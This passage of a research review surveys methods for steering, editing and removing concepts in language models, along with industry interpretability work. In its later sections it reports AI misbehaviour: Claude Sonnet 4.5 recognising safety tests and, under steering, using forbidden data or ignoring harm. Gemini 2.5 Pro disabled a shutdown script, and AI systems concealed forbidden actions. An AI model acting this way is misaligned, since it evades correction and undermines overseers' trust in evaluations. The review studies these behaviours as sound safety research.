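Features came below even the simple subtraction of averages. For every steering method, pushing harder made the model follow instructions less well.

Part of the problem was the features' labels, which an automated system had written. To get around this, *AxBench* used its training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved greatly but steering did not improve at all, which shows that a feature can reliably indicate a concept and still be a poor means of producing it.

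Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend feature steering. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several subjects, feature steering then did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better. It also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain may come from simpler concepts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in production. *Mind the coherence gap*, a smaller comparison on two Llama models with ten steering goals, also judged prompting the most reliable method and the one needing the fewest resources.

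All three studies measured how well a method adds something, which favours prompting because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is a weaker alternative for removal, because a user might talk the model out of its instructions or run the weights without them. Fine-tuning is the more relevant comparison, and Farrell and colleagues found no clear advantage for features over RMU, a fine-tuning method.

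### Steering during training

If steering a finished model damages it, developers can instead steer it while it is still learning. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Developers can subtract a persona vector whenever the finished model generates text, or they can add it during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards, which Chen and colleagues call preventative steering.

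Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait ends up in the weights. Suppose that imitating the training data requires five units of the trait. Training normally puts all five into the weights. If the added vector already supplies four, training needs to put only one into the weights, and only that one remains when the vector is removed.

Teaching a model new facts can also make it hallucinate more. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared two ways to counter this: subtracting a hallucination vector after fine-tuning, and preventative steering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the vector afterwards returned hallucination to its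 original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 percent and MMLU scores dropped substantially. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction with 79 percent accuracy on the new facts and no loss on MMLU.

That is a large difference in favour of acting early. But acting early only guards against a trait that training is about to introduce, and the developer has to know which one. It would not remove something the model learned long before.

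MMLU was also too narrow a check. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the procedure on three models and added three tests of whether the models comply with harmful requests. Within each series of runs, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points and the coherence of the answers held steady, but refusal changed a great deal. When the team steered against hallucination, the success rate of harmful requests on one test, HarmBench, fell from 61 to 22 percent in a Llama model, and from 72 to 4 percent and 91 to 6 percent in two Qwen models. Hallucination itself fell much less and stayed at 70 percent or above.

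The off-target effect was welcome here, but it may be partly an artefact, because the fine-tuning data had weakened the models' refusals and the steering may have counteracted that. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the tests disagreed. In the larger Qwen model, one test showed no change, another showed a small improvement, and the third showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a developer who used only one of the three tests could have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

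*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates three things that an edit should preserve: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under pressure, for example from an attacker. Steering models to stop refusing harmless requests largely preserved the first two when tested with ordinary prompts, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. But it consistently made them easier to jailbreak, or trick into complying with harmful requests.

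### Whether the target is really gone

These studies mostly judge an edit by how the model behaves afterwards. They count the edit as selective if the model stops giving the right answer on the targeted topic and still does well elsewhere. An edit could produce that result by removing only the targeted knowledge, or by removing nothing and only changing the model's outputs.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tests a model's ability to write French separately from its ability to understand it. Ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The feature evidently controlled whether the model produced French, and the knowledge of the language was elsewhere.

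Judged only on output and general ability, this removal would look almost perfect. The edit barely touched what the model knows, which explains both why it did so little damage to general ability and why the removal was shallow. When other edits stop a behaviour with no measurable loss of general ability, researchers should therefore test the same knowledge in another form before concluding that the edit was precise. If a model no longer writes about a dangerous procedure, for instance, they could test whether it can still recognise a mistake in a description of one.

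A shallow edit may be enough for some purposes. Blocking French output, for example, solves the problem if a model should answer in English. A shallow edit is much less satisfactory for dangerous knowledge, which could still inform answers that take another form. Farrell and colleagues accept that their method leaves the original knowledge in the weights, but suggest that it may still be useful where users can reach the model only through a company's servers. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting such edits as certified deletion.

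Permanent edits can also leave the original knowledge in the model. When Guo and colleagues changed which sport a model associated with an athlete, some of the edits left the original sport readable from the model's early layers. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that behaviour suppressed by editing sparse autoencoder features can be recovered.

Claims of recovery also need controls. If researchers push a model hard enough towards French, it will produce French words whatever the input, so those words wouldn't show that hidden knowledge had survived. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a toy network trained to suppress one feature that overlaps with another. To control for this problem, it tests recovery on inputs with and without the suppressed feature. If the recovery is real, the feature should show up in the first group and rarely in the second.

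### Relearning after removal

A harder test is to retrain the edited model. Unlike self-repair, retraining changes the model's weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

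They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many names it finds, and is 1 for a perfect result. For DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the averages over three runs were:

| Stage | F1 score on all names |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 4 epochs | 0.924 |
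| After 8 epochs | 0.928 |

After half of its neurons were wiped, the model regained nearly all of its performance in two epochs (passes through the training data).

The speed of relearning is weak evidence that the concept survived pruning, because the original fine-tuning took only three epochs and relearning was not much faster. The retraining data also contained labelled place names, so the researchers taught the model the concept again. Removing half of all neurons was far from a surgical edit, since performance collapsed on names of every kind. The experiment shows that a model can reacquire a concept after pruning, but not how much of the concept had survived. Measuring that would require comparing the pruned model with a similar one that had never learned place names. If the pruned model needed far fewer examples to reach the same score, the difference would measure what the removal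 had left behind.

Place names had mainly activated neurons in the later layers, but after retraining they activated neurons in earlier ones. These neurons had often responded to related concepts before the pruning and still did afterwards, so they became more polysemantic. Lo and colleagues recommend monitoring edited models for concepts that come back. Checking only the original neurons would miss concepts that return elsewhere in the network.

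## Models trained so that a part can be removed

Edits to a finished model often damage other abilities or fail to remove all of the target, because ordinary training doesn't keep abilities separate. Some researchers therefore change the training. If they know in advance what they will want to remove, they can make the network learn it in a region set aside for deletion. Otherwise, they can design the network so that its parts overlap less, and look for the unwanted parts after training.

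### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried the general approach. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on that neuron's own total. They replaced the usual function with one that makes the neurons compete, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

aᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the total for neuron i, and the fraction is its share of a sum that the largest totals dominate. If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an activation of about 3.8. If all four have totals of 1, each has an activation of 0.25. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. This should push training towards giving features their own neurons.

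To measure the effect, members of the team spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, half from SoLU models and half from ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

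With the new function alone, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, a loss one would expect if superposition is useful to a network. The team eliminated this loss by adding a LayerNorm step after the function. But SoLU greatly weakens a feature spread over many neurons, and LayerNorm's rescaling can make it strong again. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that some features survived in this way, hidden in activations too small for the raters to notice. An engineer who deleted a neuron with one clear meaning might therefore also delete part of a hidden feature.

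The team later added a warning to the paper that its measure covers only strong activations and is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

### Learning in a region set aside for deletion

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, chose what to remove before training began. Their method changes backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to find how a small change at each point would affect the loss. These slopes, called gradients, determine how training adjusts each weight. Gradient routing multiplies them by numbers that can differ from one training example to the next:

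gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v, u) × gradient at u × slope of u with respect to v

The sum covers every component u that uses the output of v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no gradient passes back along that connection, so the example can't change any weights through it. The α values affect only learning, so the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

To remove an ability, the team used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

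1. Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on all the text. For selected words in the labelled text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

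Anyone with labels for the unwanted text could instead leave it out of the training data, which researchers call data filtering. When the team labelled every target story, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. Gradient routing was no more resistant than RMU, the fine-tuning method for unlearning described earlier, after the researchers adjusted for gradient routing's weaker predictions in general. But when they left some of the target stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 target stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

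The advantage comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The labelled examples create useful features in the reserved region. Because that region also helps predict unlabelled text, its features already reduce the errors on similar examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In another experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption didn't occur in an older modular design that used only the reserved part or only the general part for each text.

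A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, was less selective. The team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on general web text. The damage became selective only after the team trained the model for 32 steps on web text and then retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure barely changed when the team excluded the 20 routed words, so the method had affected more than those words.

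One gradient routing experiment removed a behaviour instead of knowledge. An agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond, which it was meant to reach, and a ghost, which it was meant to avoid. The reward system could identify the square the agent reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could detect which squares were. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost under oversight but otherwise went to it if the ghost was close. With gradient routing, each episode that ended at an identified square trained one of two modules, one for the diamond and one for the ghost. When only the diamond module was used, the agent headed for the diamond even without oversight. With 5 percent of squares under oversight, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. Few behaviours divide so neatly into two, and the method works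 only if the remaining module can act sensibly by itself.

### Mislabelled text and relearning

Incomplete labels are normal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flags are harmless. A developer must therefore either discard useful text or let some dangerous text through.

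They developed a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocks gradients on their way through the network, which also distorts the learning of weights further back. The new one calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for weights outside the reserved region. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the target changes only the reserved region.
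- For text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved region is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The team first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the edited model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 percent of what the unlabelled text could have taught leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The team measured the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved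 weights, as absorption predicts.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. The reserved region was small, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared it with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first three rows of the table show how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A high figure is good for biology, and a low one is good for everything else:

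| Measure | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the models spent the time saved on biology reading more about other subjects.

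The method removed the most knowledge of biology, but whether it was the best choice depends on how much the neighbouring subjects matter. Shilov and colleagues stress that it had the highest biology loss at any given loss on those subjects. But at the end of training, the weakly filtered model was much better at medicine and chemistry and only a little better at biology. A hospital might prefer that model, though a developer worried about a few dangerous documents that had escaped the filter might not.

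The evidence that these models resist relearning is stronger than for most edits to finished models. A model edited with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, a seventh of the number needed by a model trained with selective gradient masking. Part of the difference could reflect the masked model's slightly weaker general knowledge. Compared with filtered models stopped early enough to have the same general loss, the masked model relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one in the later stages. This is still a good result, because the weakly filtered model had seen no articles labelled as biology. Neither masking nor filtering would stop an attacker from putting the missing information into the prompt.

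### Several removable modules in one model

A single reserved region gives the developer two models, one with the ability and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea so that a company could give a virologist and a security engineer different versions of the same model. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small MLP for each sensitive subject beside the main one in every layer. The output of a layer is

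h_out = E₁(h) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where E₁ is the main MLP, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In their main experiment, text on a sensitive subject always trained its own module and trained the shared parts of the network half the time. For a fifth of the general text, the researchers also switched on a random module, so that the shared parts would work with or without one.

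The model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be kept or removed independently, so a single training run gives 16 versions. The researchers compared five of these with five models trained on filtered data, which together took five times as much computing power to train as the single run. GRAM came close to matching the filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject far better than a method applied after training.

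Small LoRA adapters, trained on top of a filtered model, did about as well. They generally got worse when the team switched on several at once, whereas GRAM's modules did not. GRAM's advantage was larger when the team labelled only half of the data. Its edited model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM therefore removed more, but the edited model could still predict much of the text on those subjects. Some of that ability comes from general knowledge of language, which helps with any subject.

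Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the edited models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but not on the others. The team suggests that small models mainly learn general patterns of language, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject and so lose more when a part is removed. The trend is encouraging, although the two largest sizes had one run each and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an anomalous result for virology, the subject it kept.

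### Fewer connections or fewer active neurons

Gradient routing separates only what someone has labelled, but in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to separate everything. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which made it difficult for a model to spread a concept over many neurons.

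The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated every other component. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

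In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects quotation marks and another detects their type. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Deleting those parts would also cut the other 32 connections, and performance on the quotation task wouldn't show whether anything else relied on those. Cutting only the nine connections would be more precise.

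Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This comes close to meeting Olah and colleagues' standard for understanding a circuit, although the researchers changed the input instead of the weights.

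Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Some concepts, especially in the harder tasks, were still spread over several components that also did other work. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

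Limiting how many neurons are active may take less compute than limiting how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and, for each token, kept only the eight strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each layer. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to tell text that activated a neuron from text that did not. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. The ordinary model reached that loss with only an eighth as many neurons.

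Circuits were small here too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability, and ablating them reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value. The median circuit in 15 further examples had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and the probability that remained after ablation shows that other neurons can partly produce the same prediction.

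Within the range that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the number of active neurons affected the loss less than the width of the layer did. By their fitted formula, a layer with 8 active neurons needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. Whether this holds for large models is unknown.

Because the model's real units are known, researchers can also use it to test the tools they apply to ordinary models. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output and gave it the correct number of total and active features. Its features still had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the output directions of the closest real neurons, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder for the same layer. An engineer who relied on the autoencoder would often remove the wrong direction, even though the model's units fit the method's assumptions.

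### Readable units and the concepts spread over them

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a simple logic into the units themselves. Each MLP unit takes two readings, A and B, which always lie between 0 and 1, and calculates either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). The attention heads use the same scheme. For the result to be readable, each reading v should usually be close to 0 or 1, so training adds a penalty of v(1 − v), which is greatest halfway between them. This nearly ruined the model. If a reading has average μ, the average penalty is

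μ(1 − μ) − variance

The penalty is zero for a detector that is fully on for half of all inputs (average 0.5, variance 0.25), but also for a unit stuck at 1 (average 1, variance 0). Training could therefore satisfy the penalty with useless constants, and only 2 percent of the MLP readings remained useful detectors. Oskin added a second penalty for readings that vary too little, and let each unit learn how far to use its logical function. In the final model, 78 percent of the MLP readings and 50 percent of those in the attention heads were decisive and responded to the input. The model performed similarly to an ordinary one.

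Oskin then edited single units to make a chosen word more likely, and measured how much the predictions changed at positions where the unit was inactive. In layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), this off-target change was 184 times smaller than in an ordinary model for edits of equal strength. It was 52 times smaller in the last three layers, and in the first three there was little difference. The total change over all positions was similar in the two models, so the effects of the edits were better confined to positions where the unit was active.

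Although those edits added something to the model, removing something was much harder. Switching off any one of the units that calculate "A and B" typically had almost no effect on the loss, though switching off all of them raised it by 0.65. To find out why, Oskin removed these units' combined contribution in one layer and restored it along a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95 percent of the effect, because many units were near copies of one another. Close to the output, the same recovery took about 256 directions, because the model had spread its abstract concepts over many units. Concepts tied to particular tokens were easier to find, and a single unit could detect line breaks perfectly. These results show that a unit can have a clear meaning even if the model doesn't store a concept there.

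A further penalty on units that are active together changed this. One concept that had involved 562 units became a single editable unit, with no measured loss of quality. Such a penalty also makes the model less likely to reuse a component for several purposes, which might make it worse at combining familiar ideas in new ways. Oskin did not test for this effect, and each result comes from one run of a 125-million-parameter model.

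### What each design requires and costs

The designs differ most in what a developer has to know before training:

| Design | Needed before training | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | Nothing about the target | Little measured, but some features become harder to see | 50 billion parameters |
| Gradient routing | Examples of the target | Worse predictions on other text | 0.7 billion |
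| Selective gradient masking | Examples of the target and of harmless text | About 5% of computing power on general knowledge, 38% on related subjects | 254 million |
| GRAM | A labelled collection for each subject | Extra modules and a more complicated training process | 5 billion |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nothing about the target | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
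| Activation-sparse transformer | Nothing about the target | About eight times as many MLP neurons for the same loss | Five layers, 256 dimensions wide |
| Legible transformer | Nothing about the target | Little measured, apart from a delicate training process | 125 million |

Methods that need labels have by far the best evidence of lasting removal, because their developers deleted a whole subject and then tried to teach it to the model again. But these methods can't help with a behaviour discovered after training. They also suit virology better than sycophancy or manipulation. Documents about viruses are fairly easy to recognise, while flattery can occur in a conversation about anything and draws on social knowledge that the model needs for other purposes. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to choose the first examples, and Cloud and colleagues found that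 the results were sensitive to that choice.

The designs that need no labels let the engineer choose after training what to remove. The engineer must then find the relevant circuit and check what else uses it, as in an ordinary model, but with fewer parts to examine. These designs have been tested on very simple behaviours, such as closing a quotation or predicting "eat", and the only one tried at 50 billion parameters gave its weakest results at that size.

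Most of the language models in these studies were trained only to predict text. Companies train their models further before release, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

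## How developers use internal edits on deployed models

Developers have also edited the activations of commercial language models, which do go through this further training. They did this mostly to demonstrate a technique or test a model. In the documents described below, no developer says it has released a model with an unwanted circuit removed.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet on Anthropic's website in which the company had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In examples from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described the edit as a "precise, surgical change", unlike a system prompt or fine-tuning.

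Anthropic's edit was precise in that it changed one feature and left the weights alone, but the model then brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in most answers, whether or not it was relevant. Willison (2024) posted a recipe on his blog in which the model recommended wiping away any fog and pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. Anthropic wanted the effect to be obvious and warned users not to expect reasonable answers, so the recipe is weak evidence of how gentler edits would affect a model.

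The demonstration showed that a company can run a feature edit on a model in public use, but the edit strengthened a harmless feature and removed nothing. Anthropic hoped that, with more research, the same technique could make models safer by changing features such as those for deception. Five months later, after its bias experiments on the same model, Anthropic was less confident that steering could make targeted changes reliably.

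### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic used internal edits to check the safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Many of these tests simulate situations in which the model could do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

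Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had become more active on test scenarios during training. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers then steered against these features. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they also steered with directions calculated from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fiction and one that calls it real. Under steering, the model less often mentioned being tested, and in some versions of the experiment it misbehaved more. Nanda and colleagues put the rate of misaligned behaviour under steering at roughly 8 percent.

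Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, gives two examples of how internal edits changed the model's behaviour. In one, an automated auditor told the model to train a content filter in competition with others, and supplied user data marked "do not use". The unedited model left out all 4.1 million samples. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, the model used the data, while acknowledging that this violated the policy. In the other example, the model ran a mine that was polluting villages' drinking water. The unedited model said that this looked like a test and refused to continue, while the edited model still prioritised production after reading that 47 people had arrived at a clinic with symptoms of poisoning.

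Single transcripts vary by chance, but the combined results also showed that suppressing these representations made unethical behaviour more likely. Anthropic does not commit to one explanation. The features might restrain the model directly, or writing that it is being tested might restrain it. Noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the result could occur without any scheming to pass tests. Alternatively, suppressing a feature for suspicious content might make a model less alert to real signs of trouble.

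To find out whether the features matter when nobody edits them, the team ran 100 tempting scenarios ten times each on an earlier version of the model. They didn't use the final version because too few of its answers left out any mention of being tested. Among the earlier version's answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain a small part of the variation in behaviour, and the team doesn't know how they produce their effect.

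The audit still gave Anthropic evidence that its tests were partly measuring the model's ability to recognise them. It was also somewhat reassuring, because none of the edits made the model behave worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. But an engineer who wanted a model to behave the same way in tests and in real use might delete its representation of being tested, and in this model that could have removed a restraint on bad behaviour.

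Another Anthropic system card describes the company's attempts to inhibit the same kind of representation. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

OpenAI has found a feature that controls an unwanted behaviour more directly. Researchers had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main production models, to write insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning, then steered them to see which affected the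 model's behaviour.

The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. This is good causal evidence because adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, and because the team found the feature by comparing two versions of one model. The feature could also help predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

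Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored its good behaviour, and was more practical than steering. The small amount of training needed suggests that the bad fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a persona the model could already produce, and that persona may have remained after the repair. A developer could use the feature as a warning sign and then retrain the model without removing any part of it. The team had made these misaligned models for research, so the results don't show how either remedy would affect a model in public use.

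### Why Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority

While OpenAI was finding a use for sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in them. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features. Nanda and colleagues later wrote that they had learned little from this, because nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

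The team then tried a practical task, which it described in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), a post by Kramár and others. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The standard tool is a linear probe, which computes a score from the whole activation vector x:

score = w · x + b

Here w and b are learned from labelled examples. The team compared this probe with probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. They had expected the sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier built from meaningful features should be less likely to depend on coincidental patterns in the training data.

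The ordinary probe was nearly perfect both on new requests of the kind it was trained on and on unfamiliar kinds. A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

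In another test, the team trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some information about harmful intent. An edit to the autoencoder's features would miss that information. The experiment only measured how well the probes detected harmful intent, and did not test whether edits could remove unwanted behaviour.

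Nanda and colleagues reported similarly poor results on unlearning. They concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a hidden goal, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. The second case usually applies when developers want to remove a known behaviour.

### A more pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the team announced a broader change. It had aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, Nanda and colleagues' term for objective tests that stand in for the real goal. Researchers would start with the simplest method, even if it did not involve a model's internals.

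In the team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would shut down partway through, but it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction to follow, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. If they had assumed that the model wanted to survive and searched for a circuit to remove, they would have been trying to fix the wrong problem.

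In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to support this approach. He argued that the attempt to understand networks almost completely had contributed nothing to the audit, whereas subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts had worked. This is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, since Anthropic's system card highlights the effects of the feature for fake or suspicious content. But the autoencoders did no better than the simple directions, even though they took much more effort to train. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

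Some researchers objected. One commenter on the team's post argued that the most important discoveries tend to come from curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. Another thought the failure of the earlier approach had been foreseeable for years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research sometimes produces breakthroughs and think part of the field should continue with it. They also say they cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time. Their decision is a judgement about how best to spend the next few years and leaves open whether removing circuits is possible in principle.

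### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and finding causes

Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote decomposing networks into features, announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to achieve.

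One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, developers often need to know what the model was representing internally when it acted.

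The team's main new tool translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, V, turns an activation vector h into a written explanation, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the vector from that explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

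‖h − R(V(h))‖²

As with a sparse autoencoder, a good reconstruction suggests that the description has captured something important, but here the description is in ordinary language. The tested versions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

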